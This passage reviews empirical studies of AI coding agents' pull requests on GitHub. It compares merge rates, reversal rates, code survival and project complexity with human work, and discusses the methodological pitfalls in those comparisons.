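Simulated colleagues have no stake in the code, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards. Real projects on GitHub provide evidence of whether code is accepted and whether it lasts. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, all in projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users who like a project). Five agents opened 33,596 of the pull requests, and people opened 4,027.

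To make the comparison fairer, Kraishan kept only human pull requests from the same months and from the 810 projects that also had agent pull requests. He also capped the number from any one project. He then followed the merged changes for 90 days. For each one, he counted the later commits to the file it had altered most and searched their messages for signs that somebody had reversed a change.

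| Author | Share merged | Typical size in lines | Reversed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Kraishan found that Codex's changes were reversed significantly less often than people's, while Devin's were reversed significantly more often. The reversal rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the rate for people.

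He also searched the added code for patterns that often signal a security problem, such as a password written into the program. These appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of people's, though many such patterns are harmless. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, but its typical change was also more than nine times as long as a person's, so there was more code in which a pattern could appear.

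Length has the opposite effect on the figures for upkeep. Kraishan measures upkeep as

c = 100 × F / C

where F is the number of later commits to the most-changed file and C is the number of lines in the original change. The median is 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, which looks like a tenfold saving in maintenance. But suppose both changes need three later commits. A change of 495 lines then gets 0.6 and one of 52 lines gets 5.8. Nearly the whole gap can come from the division. On the plain count of later commits, Kraishan found only a negligible difference between Claude Code and people, and he names size as the main factor to watch.

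The agent and human changes are also loosely matched. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 projects that supplied the human ones, but the comparison of reversals uses 23,248 merged agent changes, so at least 58% of those come from projects with no human changes in the sample. Codex's low reversal rate may partly reflect the kind of project that used it. The search for reversals is also imprecise because it relies on commit messages about a file. It may count a commit that undid somebody else's change to the same file, and it misses code that a developer rewrote without saying so.

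Acceptance rates also vary with the projects studied. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 489 Python projects, where developers merged 90% of Codex's closed pull requests and 38% of Devin's. Copilot's rate was 69%, compared with 43% in Kraishan's data. The researchers also compared 2,275 merged changes from agents with the same number from people and traced which ones introduced bugs. The agents' changes introduced bugs at similar or lower rates, and most of the differences were not significant.

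All these figures for merged code measure the agents together with the people who reviewed their work. If developers reject more than half of Copilot's changes, the rest should be better than what Copilot writes on average. Review filtered some agents' work more than others', and it may have filtered out very little where developers merged their own agents' work, as most of those in Hua's study did.

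### How long a line of code survives

Reversals are rare and drastic, so other researchers have tracked how soon somebody changes individual lines of code, with conflicting results. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises some of these studies. One found that human lines last longer than those of every agent tested, while another found similar survival but more bug fixes in agents' code. Rahman and colleagues suspected that the studies' methods caused the conflict, so they analysed one dataset in 88 ways.

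The data are 854,139 lines of code that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 projects. The main result of each analysis is a hazard ratio, which is the chance that somebody changes an agent's line at a given moment divided by the same chance for a person's line. A ratio below 1 means the agent's code lasts longer. The researchers varied nine choices in the analysis, including how to follow a line through later versions, whether to count copied third-party code, and how to calculate the margin of error.

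For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees, the choices of analysis changed the size of the difference but hardly ever its direction, and the agents' code tended to last longer than people's. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed people changing Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three did, and shuffling the "agent" and "human" labels produced about as many such results. The researchers never detected a difference when they compared code within the same projects.

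An invented example shows why this choice matters so much. Devin adds 1,000 lines to each of 50 projects, 50,000 in all. One project drops a feature and deletes its 1,000 lines in an afternoon. That was one decision, but an analysis that treats lines as independent counts it 1,000 times. A textbook formula estimates how many independent lines the data are really worth:

effective lines = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

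Here n is the total number of lines, m is the number per project and ρ measures how alike the outcomes of lines in the same project are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the 50,000 lines give only as much information as about 500 independent lines. This makes the margin of error about ten times as wide, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent lines. If people changed 32% of Devin's lines and 30% of their own, the difference would clearly count against Devin with a margin of half a point, but would be inconclusive with a margin of five points.

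Kraishan's analysis doesn't account for this kind of clustering, as Rahman and colleagues point out. His result against Devin, 14.5% reversed compared with 11.5%, is therefore doubtful. The gap for Codex is much larger and may well remain under a stricter calculation, but nobody has published one.

Tracking a line by its number in the file, as some researchers do, can mislead just as badly. If a programmer inserts a comment at the top, every line below moves down by one, and this method can report changes that nobody made. When Rahman and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 36% of the changes it reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows the line itself. Results also depend on whether each line or each pull request counts once. In the team's earlier study, agents' code lasted significantly longer when each pull request counted once (hazard ratio 0.83). The difference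 was smaller and no longer significant when each line counted once (0.91), because a few enormous pull requests dominated the data, the largest human one adding more than 34,000 lines.

### Two readings of the same record

Once agents' code was in a popular project, people mostly kept it about as long as human code, reverted it about as often and found no more bugs in it. On a favourable reading, that is a respectable record for models from the first half of 2025, which are far behind today's.

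The results are less favourable for whole projects than for single changes. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared projects that adopted agents with similar ones that had not, using the same kind of staggered comparison as Chen and Stratton's study of firms. Warnings from a program that checks code for likely faults rose by about 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%. In 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI tools, the number of lines added each month rose by 77%. In 117 projects that already used AI editors, the gain in speed soon faded, but the code still became more complex. Carlini's compiler, in which new features kept breaking old ones, is an extreme example of where this can lead.

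Both readings can be true. A hundred changes may each be as clean as a person's and still leave a program that nobody fully understands, particularly if reviewers are as stretched as they were in Chen and Stratton's firms. But some of the project-level increase in complexity probably had a cause other than agents. In the 117 projects with AI editors, complexity was already significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first use of an agent. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning.

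Survival is also an ambiguous measure of quality. Code may stay unchanged because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to change it. Developers rewrite even good code when a product succeeds and customers ask for more features.

The largest problem with all these studies is that nobody assigned the work at random. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers use agents mostly for repetitive, well-structured jobs. Suppose that projects reverse 4% of easy changes and 20% of hard ones, regardless of who wrote them. If 13% of Codex's changes and 47% of people's are hard, projects will reverse 6.1% of Codex's changes and 11.5% of people's. Those are the rates Kraishan found, even though the agent and the people are equally good in this example. Matching by project and month can't remove this difference in difficulty, because it arises when a developer decides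 which jobs to give the agent.

The human group also includes some automated and AI-assisted work. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 of its pull requests and estimated that bots had opened 21%, mostly to update software the projects rely on. These added so few lines that they didn't affect the results. A further 5.5% showed traces of AI use not flagged in the data set. Developers who used an AI assistant on their own computers without mentioning it would leave no trace, so the comparison may partly be between two kinds of AI-assisted work.

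A project could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning each job to be done with or without AI, as METR did, and then tracking both sets of changes for a year. It would still have to find developers willing to do half of the jobs by hand.
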